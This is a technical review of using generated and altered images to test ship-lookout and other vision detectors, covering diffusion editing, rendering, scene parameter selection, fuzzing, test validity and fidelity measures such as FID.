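With many diffusion models, an encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of cells, the model edits this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. This takes much less computation than editing the pixels directly. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, each cell stands for a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. The patch has 192 colour values and the cell has only 4 numbers, so the encoder has to discard a lot of detail.

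The ship at 15 km covers about 3 cells by 0.4. Those cells also encode the sea, the sky and the line between them. The ship may survive as a smear, because each cell's four numbers can encode some detail smaller than the cell. It may also change shape, or disappear because the decoder produces the empty horizon that is more usual. At 70 pixels per degree, the ship would still be only one cell high.

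A tester could enlarge the area around the ship before editing it, so that the ship covers more cells, but this adds no real detail. The model might sharpen the blurred shape as if it were a nearby ship out of focus, adding windows and railings that no camera could resolve at 15 km.

In *SafeSea*, Tran, Shipard and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to put rougher seas into drone photographs of boats, but had trouble keeping objects intact. They took 300 photographs of calm water and had the model repaint everything outside the labelled boxes. One classifier then graded the new sea from 1 (gentle ripples) to 4 (moderate waves), and another checked whether the boats still looked like boats. Of about 97,000 edited images, 69,694 passed.

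An image passed the check if at least one boat survived the editing, which is too weak a rule for a test set. If a photograph has four labelled boats and the editing ruins three, the image can pass while its labels still list all four. A detector that finds the one remaining boat would then have a recall of 0.25. The check was also unreliable, with 75% accuracy on test images.

Tran and colleagues used the edited images to test a detector trained on calm seas, and its score fell as the sea became rougher. Real waves could well have this effect, but so could damage to the boats from the editing. The boat check passed 89% of the images in the calmest grade and 74% in the roughest, so the rough images that passed probably also contained more ruined boats. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the number and size of surviving boats affect the scores, and that larger objects survived better. They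 did not compare the results with real rough seas.

### Shrinking a close-up

An engineer can also simulate a distant ship by shrinking a nearby one in an image. Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) at Howard University tried this in *Evaluating Generative Image Expansion for Long-Range Maritime Vision Tasks*. They want to build a system that describes naval vessels in words and distinguishes friendly ones from others, but their pictures showed few distant ships.

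The researchers started with about 100 still frames of naval vessels from online videos. They reduced the frames to a half, a quarter or an eighth of their original width and height, placed them on a larger canvas and used image generators to fill in the surroundings, which produced 882 variants. The generated share of the picture grows quickly as the ship shrinks. The original frame covers a quarter of the canvas at half size, but less than 2% at an eighth.

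Nias and colleagues compared five tools and rated only Photoshop's Generative Fill as stable. They rated ChatGPT, Midjourney, Google's Vertex AI Studio and a self-hosted Meta model as unstable.

Two annotators graded the images as poor, moderate or high. They gave a high grade only if the ship kept its shape and proportions, the background was plausible and suited the ship, and there were no noticeable artefacts. They graded an image as poor if it had even one major fault.

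Nias and colleagues measured agreement between annotators using measures that included Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the images in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.51 at half size, 0.53 at a quarter and 0.21 at an eighth. These figures cover 486 of the variants, only 98 of them at the smallest size. Giving the generator a written prompt did not clearly improve agreement. The correlation was 0.51 with a prompt and 0.48 without one.

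Nias and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the smallest images are too ambiguous for people to interpret consistently. But the correlation could also drop because the annotators gave nearly all of these images the same grade. If each annotator graded 94 of the 98 smallest images as poor and 4 as moderate, but chose different images for the moderate grade, they would agree on 90 images, yet the correlation would be slightly below zero. The published results don't include the number of images with each grade, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. Either way, the smallest images look like bad test material, because images that everyone considers poor are no more useful than images that people disagree about.

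The grades are also weak evidence of how a detector would behave, because Nias and colleagues did not run a vision model on the images. An image that looks fine to both annotators could still cause a detector to make errors.

Shrinking a frame to an eighth of its width may still leave the ship looking too close to be near the horizon. A 200 m ship that fills half the width of a 1,920-pixel frame is 960 pixels long. At an eighth of that, it is 120 pixels long, as it would be at 2.8 km in the example camera. To make it look 15 km away, the engineer would have to shrink it to about one forty-fourth of its original length.

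### What shrinking leaves out

Shrinking a photograph of a ship does not show accurately how it would look from farther away. If a tester photographs a ship at 2 km with the example camera and reduces the picture to an eighth of its width and height to represent 16 km, the ship is the right size, but several other things are wrong.

Shrinking an image of a ship at 2 km to make it look 16 km away doesn't add the haze that comes with the extra distance. Even on a clear day with 40 km visibility, by the fog equation, a ship keeps 82% of its contrast at 2 km and 21% at 16 km. The shrunken ship keeps the contrast it had at 2 km, which is about four times what it should be at 16 km.

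The background is wrong as well. From a camera 25 m up, the lower two-thirds of a 30 m ship appear against the sea at 2 km. At 16 km, the waterline lies almost exactly on the horizon, so nearly the whole ship appears against the sky. Shrinking the photograph narrows the strip of sea between the waterline and the horizon but doesn't remove it. A grey hull could be much easier to find against a bright sky than against dark water, or the other way round. For a ship beyond the horizon, the tester would also have to cut off the lower part of the hull.

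The last problem is that a shrunken ship has too little noise and blur. Reducing a picture to an eighth of its width and height typically averages each block of 64 pixels into one, which cuts random noise to about an eighth of its original level. It also narrows the blur from the lens to an eighth of its width in pixels. When a real camera records a ship 3 pixels high, the noise and blur are at full strength.

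A tester could correct most of this by fading the ship, moving it up to the horizon and then applying a sensor model, but would need the original distance and camera height, which are rarely available for frames taken from online videos.

### Turning day into fog or night

If the original photograph already contains distant ships, the tester can leave them in place and change only the weather or the light. Henriksson, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MariData*, built a system that does this to produce training images for autonomous ships. They collected 7,000 pictures, mainly from the websites Unsplash and Kaggle: 2,894 by day, 2,283 at sunrise or sunset, 1,120 in fog and 703 at night. They dropped a planned storm category because its pictures varied too much.

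Henriksson and colleagues used CycleGAN-turbo, an image-translation network that can learn from unmatched pictures like these. During training, the network translates a picture from day to fog and back again, and is penalised for differences from the original. This discourages it from erasing a ship, because it would have to restore the ship when translating back to day.

CycleGAN-turbo is built on a diffusion model that shrinks each side of the picture eightfold. To keep small objects, it has skip connections, which carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the compressed image. These connections start switched off, and training determines how much detail they carry.

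Henriksson and colleagues compared the results with those of HiDT, an older translation network. In a sunset version of a pier with moored boats, HiDT blurred most of the vessels while CycleGAN-turbo kept their outlines. In a night scene with dozens of boats on open water, CycleGAN-turbo kept the fleet and HiDT did not. Elsewhere, it turned a small boat into a dark spot of the right size and shape.

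These examples are promising, but Henriksson and colleagues judged them by eye. They did not count how many small objects survived or run a detector on the translated pictures. They also resized the pictures to 286 × 286 pixels and used crops of 256 × 256. If a tester shrank a 1,920-pixel frame to that size, the ship at 15 km would be 3 pixels long before translation. Cutting small tiles from the full-size frame would avoid this, but the network might behave differently on tiles that contain little except sea and sky.

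In fog, preserving a distant ship can itself be an error, because real fog hides distant objects before near ones. Henriksson and colleagues control the strength of the fog by mixing the translated picture with the original in the same proportion for every pixel, so a strength of 0.7 means 70% translated picture and 30% original. If the translated picture completely hides both a boat at 500 m and a ship at 15 km, both keep 30% of their daytime contrast after mixing. That contrast corresponds to a visibility of 1.6 km for the boat but 49 km, which is clear air, for the ship.

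Uniform fog would not look like this. In 1.6 km visibility, a ship at 15 km would be invisible, so a lookout that finds it in the mixed picture gets credit for a detection that would be impossible at sea. A lookout that reports only the near boat is marked as missing the ship, even though its answer would be right in real fog.

### Why a false light changes the correct answer

Translation from day to night worked worst. Most of the night pictures showed harbours and lit coastlines, so the network learned to associate night with electric lights. It added lights and their reflections to open water where the daytime picture had nothing, and the effect became stronger as Henriksson and colleagues increased the translation strength. When translating from night to day, the network replaced dimly lit buildings on the shore with dense forest.

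An invented tree on the shore probably matters little to a ship lookout, but an invented light on open water is a serious error, because at night a ship's lights are often the only part of it that a camera can record. Navigation rules fix the colours and positions of these lights so that other crews can tell which way the ship is heading. A single white light low on the water could be the stern light of a ship ahead.

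If the lookout reports a vessel there, the report is reasonable given the picture, but the test counts it as a false positive because it uses the daytime labels. A developer who trusts that score might raise the detector's cut-off or train it to ignore isolated lights, which would make the lookout more dangerous.

The opposite problem is that real ships in the picture may end up without lights. By day their lights are usually off or too faint to notice, and the network has no record of which lights each ship should show after dark. If it turns a ship into a dark shape, the label still marks a ship there, so the test measures whether the lookout can find unlit ships. That hazard is worth testing, but it is different from ordinary traffic at night. A renderer handles this better because the scene description includes each ship's heading, so the designer can put the correct lights in the correct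 places.

Fine detail carried over from the original picture can also be wrong when the new picture is meant to imitate another kind of camera. Short-wave infrared cameras record light with wavelengths slightly longer than the eye can see. Paint, water and sky look different at these wavelengths, so a ship's markings may change or vanish. *From visible imagery to synthetic short-wave infrared for maritime ship detection* (2026) describes a system that renders ships in visible light and uses CycleGAN-turbo to translate the pictures into infrared. The translator could keep detail that belonged to the visible picture. Adding a measure of structural similarity to the training objective brought the pictures closer to real infrared ones. Training with these pictures improved a ship detector when real data was scarce, but this is again evidence about training rather than testing.

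### Comparing synthetic and real results at sea

Rendering avoids invented lights and lost ships, but a network can score well on rendered ships and still do badly on real ones. *Leveraging synthetic imagery for collision-at-sea avoidance* (2019) describes a network that sorted ships by heading into four zones, from imminent collision to no danger. The researchers used 800,000 of the one million rendered images in their NAVHAZ-Synthetic set and held back a fifth of those 800,000 for checking. The network was wrong on 3% of the held-back images and on 70% of 200 real photographs, where random guessing would have been wrong on 75%. Further training on a few hundred real photographs reduced the error to 36.5%. The ships were generally in the centre of the frame, so the task did not test whether the network could find them on a horizon.

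Raza, Prokopova and colleagues (2022), in *SimuShips*, found a similar mismatch with a detector. They made 9,471 simulated images of vessels, rocks and buoys along a route near Turku in Finland, and used them alongside real photographs from the same area. When trained only on real images, the detector had an mAP50 of 0.614 on real test images and 0.281 on simulated ones. Adding simulated images to the training set raised the score on simulated images to 0.873, but the score on real images rose only to 0.618.

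A developer with only the simulated test would have thought the detector was three times as good as before. Part of the rise is probably because Raza and colleagues split the simulated images at random between training and test sets. Many test images may therefore have been near copies of training images, with the same ships in the same places.

More recent maritime projects mostly avoid this problem by testing on real data. *Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation* (2025), for example, describes a detector trained on a mix of real and synthetic images but tested only on real ones. The detector still had difficulty with very small or distant vessels in poor light, and sometimes produced false positives near the horizon. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) presents a simulator for groups of uncrewed boats. Pretraining on its simulated lidar data raised a detector's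 AP on real data from 0.07 to 0.38 when only a tenth of the real training data was available. That detector covered only 100 m in each direction, far short of the horizon.

Testing how well synthetic images work at long range would require running the same detector on paired real and synthetic images of distant ships. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is probably *Comparing Photorealism in Game Engines for Synthetic Maritime Computer Vision Datasets* (Sharma, Carrillo-Perez and Barnes, 2024), which covers ships in a harbour. It recreates 52 photographs of a port basin in Bremerhaven, Germany, in the game engines Unity and Unreal, using a scale model of the site and 21 ship models.

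A detector trained on real photographs of the same basin had an mAP of 76.5% on 701 real images. Replacing the 52 photographs with their Unity copies lowered the score to 72.3%, and replacing them with the Unreal copies lowered it to 71.7%. Removing the sunlight or the water from the Unity scenes lowered the Unity score by another 3 points, while removing the simulated lens distortion made no difference.

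The labels mattered more than any of these effects. Unity's automatic tool outlined the whole hull, including the part under water, but the people who labelled the photographs marked only the part above the surface. With the automatic labels, the score dropped to 62.7%.

These results don't show how the detector did on the 52 pairs. If mAP were a simple average over images, failing completely on 52 out of 701 would lower it by less than 6 points, but the automatic labels lowered it by almost 14, possibly because mAP gives every class of ship equal weight, so a few images of a rare class can have a large effect. The modelled area was only 1,000 m by 500 m, so even the most distant ships were many times larger in the frame than a ship on the horizon would be.

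A long-range version of this experiment looks feasible. Jokela and Kauvo already had fixed cameras and recordings of identified ships at known distances, and one of their project partners was AILiveSim, whose simulator Raza and colleagues used for their images. An engineer could render the same ships at the same positions, matching the haze and camera noise in the recordings, and run the same detector on the real and rendered versions. For a lookout, the most useful result would be the distance at which the detector first detects each ship in each version.

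## How are rare and hazardous conditions chosen?

A generator can produce far more scenes than anyone could use, so the tester has to choose. The tester starts from the system's stated operating conditions, called its operational design domain. For example, the domain of a lookout system might be coastal water from dawn to dusk, with at least 300 m visibility. The tester turns each condition into a parameter with a range, adds parameters for the ships it has to find, and then picks values for the parameters to define each scene.

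### From a stated domain to a list of parameters

In 2016, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, applied these steps to a camera system that warns the pilots of light aircraft about other aircraft. The system's requirements limited the tests to altitudes of 200 to 2,000 m, speeds of 100 to 200 km/h, and daylight without rain, thunderstorms or flight through clouds. The researchers allowed up to three flying objects per scene, from six types: an airliner, a light aircraft, a glider, a helicopter, a hot-air balloon and a flock of geese. They also chose six kinds of sky and three kinds of ground.

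Ranges alone would allow impossible scenes, such as an aircraft flying backwards, so the list also needs rules about which values can occur together. Murschitz and colleagues wrote these rules in a form that a logic solver can check. They also defined six scenarios, each with its own rules. In the overtaking scenario, for example, the other aircraft has to start behind the camera. One scenario contained no other aircraft, so every detection in it was a false alarm.

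The tests for that scenario covered all 18 combinations of sky and ground. Most false alarms occurred over cities, and adding simulated atmospheric effects reduced them. A tester who assumed that haze always makes detection harder might not have expected that reduction.

A similar list for the lookout could have six parameters with five values each:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Visibility | 300, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 m |
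| Distance to the ship | 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 m |
| Type of ship | container ship, ferry, trawler, yacht, rowing boat |
| View of the ship | bow, bow quarter, side, stern quarter, stern |
| Sun | high, low behind the camera, low to one side, low ahead, just below the horizon |
| Sea | flat, ripples, small waves, moderate waves, rough |

Reducing visibility to five values is already risky. In the haze experiment by Feng and colleagues, the detector's score collapsed between 800 m and 500 m. Testing only those five values would show that the score is much lower at 500 m than at 1,000 m, but not where the collapse begins.

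### Grids, random draws and pairs

A full grid contains every combination of parameter values. With six parameters and five values each, that is 5⁶ = 15,625 scenes. If each frame takes ten minutes to render, the grid takes 109 days on one machine. A seventh parameter with five values would multiply the rendering time by five.

Random sampling avoids this growth because the tester can stop at any number of scenes, but it leaves some combinations of values untested. Six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 375 pairs of values in total. A random scene has a 1 in 25 chance of containing any particular pair of values, such as a rowing boat with the sun low ahead. After 25 random scenes, the chance that the pair is still missing is (24/25)²⁵ = 0.36, so the tester should expect to miss about 135 of the 375.

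Well-chosen scenes can cover all 375 with the same effort. This is called pairwise coverage. To construct the set, number the values of each parameter from 0 to 4 and take every combination of two numbers a and b from 0 to 4, which gives 25 scenes. In each scene, set the six parameters to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. With a = 3 and b = 1, the values are 3, 1, 4, 0, 1 and 2. In the table, this is a rowing boat 400 m away in 2,000 m visibility, viewed from the bow, with the sun low behind the camera and small waves. Because 5 is a prime number, the values of any two parameters determine a and b. Every pair of values therefore occurs in exactly one scene. No smaller set could work, since two parameters alone have 25 combinations and a scene contains only one of them. The 25 frames would take just over four hours to render.

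Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions together. A lookout might find rowing boats in ripples or against a low sun, but miss them when a low sun glitters on ripples. The example has 2,500 such triples, and the 25 scenes contain 500 of them, so a failure that needs one particular triple has a 20% chance of appearing. Covering every triple takes at least 125 scenes, and a similar construction achieves that number.

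One condition can also make another irrelevant. If the ship is farther away than the visibility, less than 2% of its contrast remains and the frame is effectively empty. This happens in 10 of the 25 combinations of visibility and distance in the table, and therefore in 10 of the 25 scenes. Those scenes can reveal false positives, but they don't test whether the lookout finds a yacht or a ship viewed from the stern. The tester could avoid this by setting the distance as a share of the visibility, for example a quarter or a half.

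The tester also can't tell from one failed scene what caused the failure, because the scene contains 15 pairs of values. To find the cause, the tester can change one parameter at a time, which takes 24 more scenes if they try every alternative value. Hofmeijer and colleagues say this kind of controlled experiment uses synthetic data as a "probe".

Parameters such as distance and sun angle are continuous, so testers don't have to restrict them to five values. Murschitz and colleagues used low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads points evenly so that no large region of the parameter space stays empty. Their software checked each point against the rules and drew another if the scene was impossible. After repeated failures, it used the solver to construct a valid scene.

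### Searching for failures

A tester draws up a grid or a pairwise set before running any test, whereas a search uses each result to choose the next scene. Suppose a lookout detects a trawler with a confidence of 0.9. The search software makes several slightly altered copies of the scene, runs the lookout on them and keeps the one that gives the lowest confidence. It repeats this from the copy it kept until the confidence falls below the cut-off and the lookout misses the trawler.

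A search can get stuck at a scene where every small change raises the vision system's confidence, even though other scenes would lower it further. It helps to start from many different scenes and to reward the software for finding failures unlike the earlier ones. The tester also has to prevent useless results. For example, without a rule about how much of the trawler must remain visible, the simplest way to lower the confidence is to thicken the fog until the trawler disappears.

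Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five tools that search for failures in image classifiers, systems that assign one label to a whole image. The tools differ in what they change:

- DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. Riccio and Tonella consider the results more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because such changes rarely occur unless the camera malfunctions.
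- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers from which a generative model makes an image. The result can be realistic and quite different from any image in the original dataset.
- DeepJanus changes a description of the object. It stores a handwritten digit as a set of curves, for example, and moves their control points.

Changing the parameters of a rendered harbour is most like the method used by DeepJanus, which needs a good model of the subject. Riccio and Tonella found no workable model for complex photographs and left DeepJanus out of the part of their study that used them.

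Because the software deliberately moves towards failures, the share of failures among its scenes doesn't indicate how often the system would fail in service.

### Hazard checklists

Grids and searches only use the parameters on the list. To find parameters for the list, a tester can use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a plant into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm it could do.

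In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed light from its source to the software and divided the route into seven parts: light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Pairing the parts' 52 properties with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, some with several meanings and others with none. After a year of work, with at least three people on each part, they had listed 947 hazards.

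The guide words also suggest hazards for a ship lookout:

| Guide word | Example from CV-HAZOP | Possible case at sea |
|---|---|---|
| No | An object has no texture | A plain grey hull in flat light |
| More | A light source is stronger than expected | The low sun turns part of the frame white |
| Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The bridge window reflects a lamp inside |
| Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | A row of identical mooring buoys |
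| Faster | An object moves faster than expected | A speedboat crosses between two frames |

A checklist can also show what an existing dataset lacks. Zendel and colleagues used one to check datasets for stereo vision, in which software estimates distances from two cameras side by side. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 hazards relevant and looked for them in three well-known datasets. The most varied dataset, 194 image pairs recorded on roads, contained 76 of the 289, or 26%. The other two contained 57 and 34. All three lacked many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor. For a ship lookout, these include fog and camera noise. Each missing entry also roughly specifies what a new test image should show.

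To test whether the hazards affect accuracy, Zendel and colleagues outlined them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. On every dataset, each algorithm's error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as over the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions had roughly the same error rate as the whole image. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) used five datasets and nine algorithms and again found that frames with hazards tended to be difficult. The checklist therefore leads experts to difficult images, but neither study shows how many of those images the same experts would have found without it.

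The list has since grown to more than 1,000 entries, according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a 2023 dissertation. In the stereo experiment, however, a single image was enough to cover an entry, so light mist would count as much as dense fog. A checklist is therefore more useful for deciding which parameters to include than for deciding how far to vary them.

### Altering real scenes so that the answer is known

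Testers can also create unusual scenes by recombining real ones. Fuzzing, a long-established software test, feeds a program many altered inputs and records which ones cause failures. Random changes to a photograph can make its labels wrong, so Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, changed the photograph and its labels together. If their tool adds a car to a street, it also labels the car's pixels as "car".

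The tool edits Cityscapes street photographs by adding a car, adding a person or changing the colour of a car. To add a car, it cuts one out of another photograph and pastes it at the same position in the frame. The size and perspective will be roughly right if the two views are similar, so the tool compares their vanishing points, where parallel lines such as kerbs appear to meet. It also checks that the lower left corner of the car's bounding box is on the road and that the car is about as bright as the area it will cover.

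Woodlief and colleagues made 50,000 images with each kind of change and ran five leading segmentation systems on all of them. They counted a failure when the share of correctly labelled pixels was at least one percentage point lower than on the original photograph. They found 1,210 failures, from 884 of the 150,000 images. Added cars caused 877 of the failures, added people 280 and new colours 53. In one case, a person pasted in front of a bus led a system to label the bus as a train. The two systems with the best scores on the original benchmark had the most failures, 477 and 211.

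Adding an object took about 0.6 seconds, whereas labeling a driving image by hand took more than 90 minutes on average in earlier work that Woodlief and colleagues cite. The number of failures was still rising after 150,000 images.

The one-point threshold excludes some of the most important errors. A person 100 pixels high and 40 wide covers 0.2% of a Cityscapes photograph, which has about two million pixels. A system could leave that person unlabelled and the test would not count it as a failure. For a lookout, the tester would have to score the added ship rather than the whole image.

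Many of the failures also came from images that no camera could have recorded. Some cars had no shadow or were lit from the wrong direction, and one stood on top of a person walking a dog. Woodlief and colleagues inspected every image that caused a drop of more than five points and rejected any that at least one of the three found unrealistic. For four of the five systems, they rejected between 47% and 75% of these images. In a sample of images that caused smaller drops, they rejected between 11% and 43%. They also trained a filter to do this automatically, but it could not separate realistic from unrealistic images.

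### When the test is wrong

An altered image is invalid as a test if it no longer shows anything that belongs to the task, or if it shows something clearly but has the wrong label. SafeSea, the diffusion system that added rough seas to drone photographs, sometimes ruined the boats in them but left their labels in place. Validity doesn't depend on realism, because a crude picture of a ship can still be recognisable.

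Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge the output of their five search tools. They started from images of a handwritten 5, a 5 on a house number and a pizza, and kept only images that the classifier got wrong. Two people judged each image. Nearly all the handwritten digits were still recognisable as digits, and so were most of the house numbers. Many, however, had become a different digit:

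| Tool | Handwritten digits that kept their label | House numbers that kept their label | Photographs that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | not tested |

These percentages exclude images that people could not recognise or disagreed about. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's house-number images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. In one case, the tool had turned the 5 into a 1, so the test recorded an error when a classifier correctly answered "1". On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

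Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each compresses an image and reconstructs it with a network trained on the same data as the classifier, then rejects the image if the reconstruction is poor. The validators accepted 84% of all images and agreed with people in 78% of cases. They rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which were black and white, though people could read 61% of them. They accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, but people accepted only 60% of them. Such a validator is risky for rare conditions, since one trained on clear days might discard good images of fog because they are unusual.

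The small images and older generators in this study limit how far its results apply to current tools. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a diffusion-based method. One model describes a photograph in words, and a language model suggests changes that should not alter the correct answer, such as replacing cloud with snow. A diffusion model then makes a new image from the revised description, guided by the edges in the original photograph.

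People judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images (99.7%) still matched their labels. Among images that the classifier got wrong, only 82.7% did. A lower rate is expected there, because images with wrong labels are concentrated among the failures. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test images have the wrong label and that a good classifier misclassifies 1% of the other 980. The test will report about 30 failures, 20 of them caused by wrong labels.

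The two figures are inconsistent. The classifier got 53% of all the generated images wrong. If 17% of those were invalid, then at least 9% of all the images were, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images instead of one. Baresi and colleagues used two types of questions, which may explain the mismatch. The lower figure matters to a tester who wants to know whether a reported failure is real.

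Baresi and colleagues also altered images from a driving dataset that was itself synthetic. Vehicles remained in all 24 images on which the judges agreed, but pedestrians remained in only 11 of 13 (84.6%). With so few images, the true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 98%. The system under test made far more errors on pedestrians in the altered images than in the originals, and some of the increase could be due to pedestrians that the alteration removed.

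A single validity rate can also fail to show how many images people are unsure about. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) therefore reports three results from human judges: how many images kept their label, how good the images looked, and how many the judges could not decide on.

### Requiring success only where people succeed

Some valid images are so degraded that no camera system could reasonably be expected to pass a test on them. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes using human performance to set the limit on degradation. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the system's answers either.

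To apply this rule, they measured different kinds of change on a common scale, using visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF is a measure of image quality that is 1 when an altered image is as good as the original and approaches 0 as quality falls. They defined the visual change as 1 − VIF, or 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in images with eight kinds of alteration, including blur, noise, frost and changes in brightness.

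The results give two requirements for each alteration. For frost, the system's accuracy must not drop up to a visual change of 0.84, and its answers must stay as consistent as people's did up to a visual change of 0.91. Checking consistency doesn't require labels, because the tester only compares the answers before and after the alteration. Hu and colleagues checked 13 classifiers this way and report finding weaknesses that existing methods missed.

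For an automated lookout, the tester could show watch officers simulated fog, find the visibility at which they begin to miss ships, and require the detector to match their performance down to that visibility. This would also settle how to score a ship that the generator has placed in the fog but that nobody could see. However, the measure of visual change suits blur, noise and contrast, and would not work for an added ship or a false light.

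Human performance is also not always good enough for safety. An officer who can't see a ship in 300 m visibility can still collide with it, and an infrared camera may be fitted because people can't see in the dark. When people can't see the ship, the developer still has to decide whether another sensor must detect it or the condition lies outside the system's domain.

### What the list leaves out

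Every method that draws on a parameter list is limited to what someone thought to include. Murschitz and colleagues acknowledge that a closed description may not cover every outdoor situation, but argue that writing it down at least makes the limits of the test data clear. Their six types of flying object include geese but not paragliders or drones, so a detector could pass every scene they generated and still miss a paraglider.

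Coverage figures don't show such gaps, because they are percentages of the list. The 25 lookout scenes cover 100% of the pairs in the table, but the table has no row for rain on the bridge window. If an officer reports that the lookout misses ships behind wet glass, the tester can add that row. The construction above works for at most six parameters, so the new list would need more than 25 scenes. Zendel and colleagues likewise intend to extend their checklist with lessons from systems in operation, so some hazards will enter the list only after they have caused problems.

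## How is the closeness of synthetic to real images measured?

After generating a scene, the tester has to check how closely the image matches what a real camera would have recorded. The result depends on what they compare. A detector may draw the same bounding box around a rendered ship as around the real one even if the shade of grey is wrong, and it may miss another rendered ship that looks right to a person.

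*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four kinds of fidelity for single images, based on pixels, the internal features of the system under test, its outputs and the safety consequences of those outputs. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth, based on the evidence behind the outputs.

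| What the tester compares | Example for a ship lookout | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels and image statistics | Colours and textures of real and rendered fog | The absence of a small ship |
| Internal features | Values inside the detector | Which values affect the output |
| Outputs | Boxes around ships | Matching boxes with different causes |
| Safety consequences | Whether the detector misses a ship on a collision course | Hazards missing from the scene description |
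| Evidence | Parts of the image that the boxes depend on | Errors in the method that finds those parts |

### Comparing pixels and image statistics

The simplest measure is the mean squared error. The tester subtracts each pixel of the synthetic image from the same pixel of its real counterpart, squares the differences and averages them. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the ship at 15 km covers about 66 pixels. If the ship is 140 brightness levels darker than the sky and the generator leaves it out, the error is 66 × 140² / 2,073,600 = 0.62. If the generator keeps the ship but makes the whole image one level brighter, which nobody would notice, the error is 1, so this image scores worse than the one without the ship.

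More elaborate measures match human judgement more closely. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal values. Both measures still average over the whole image, so a few pixels on the horizon have little effect on the score.

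These measures need paired images, meaning a real and a synthetic image of the same scene from the same viewpoint. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets instead. Software runs every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and takes 2,048 feature values from a late layer. It then calculates the mean of each feature over the set, and a covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The distance is

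FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^(1/2))

where μ_r and μ_s are the means for the real and synthetic sets, Σ_r and Σ_s are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, this becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_s)² + (σ_r − σ_s)²

where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and 6 and 1 in the synthetic ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

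Because FID uses only means and covariances, it can be zero for two very different sets of images. Suppose a feature is 3 in clear air and 7 in thick fog, and half of the real images show each. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. A synthetic set of mostly light haze, with values in a bell curve around 5, can have the same mean and standard deviation.

A generator can also leave out a small, critical object with little effect on the score. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 real images contain a small boat dead ahead, and that a boat raises the feature by 0.5. Apart from the boats, the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets. Leaving out all 20 boats shifts the mean by 0.01 and hardly changes the spread, so the FID is about 0.0001. If the generator instead keeps every boat but adds a faint tint that raises the feature by 0.1 in every image, the FID is 0.01,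 about a hundred times as high. A distant boat would probably have even less effect, because Inception works on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, which leaves the ship at 15 km less than 1 pixel high.

FID is also unreliable for small sets of images, where it tends to be too high. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few dozen photographs of a ship in fog are too few to estimate them.

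### Do image measures predict how a system will behave?

Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, tested ten image measures on 2,126 frames from KITTI, a set of street recordings from Karlsruhe. They compared each frame with its counterparts in two versions of the virtual copy, Virtual KITTI, and with compressed versions of the frame itself. They then ran an object detector on all the images and treated its output on each original frame as the correct answer, so the scores measured only how much the output changed.

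LPIPS was the best predictor, with a correlation of −0.74 between the image difference and the detector's mAP. For small objects, the correlation was only −0.55. FID showed the same pattern, with −0.69 for all objects and −0.49 for small ones. (The correlations are negative because the score falls as the image difference grows.)

These figures probably overstate how well the measures work. Steinhauser and colleagues pooled simulated images with compressed ones, some of them compressed by a factor of more than 400. Compression that heavy damages both the picture and the detector's output, which produces a correlation on its own. The published figures don't show how well the measures work for simulated images alone.

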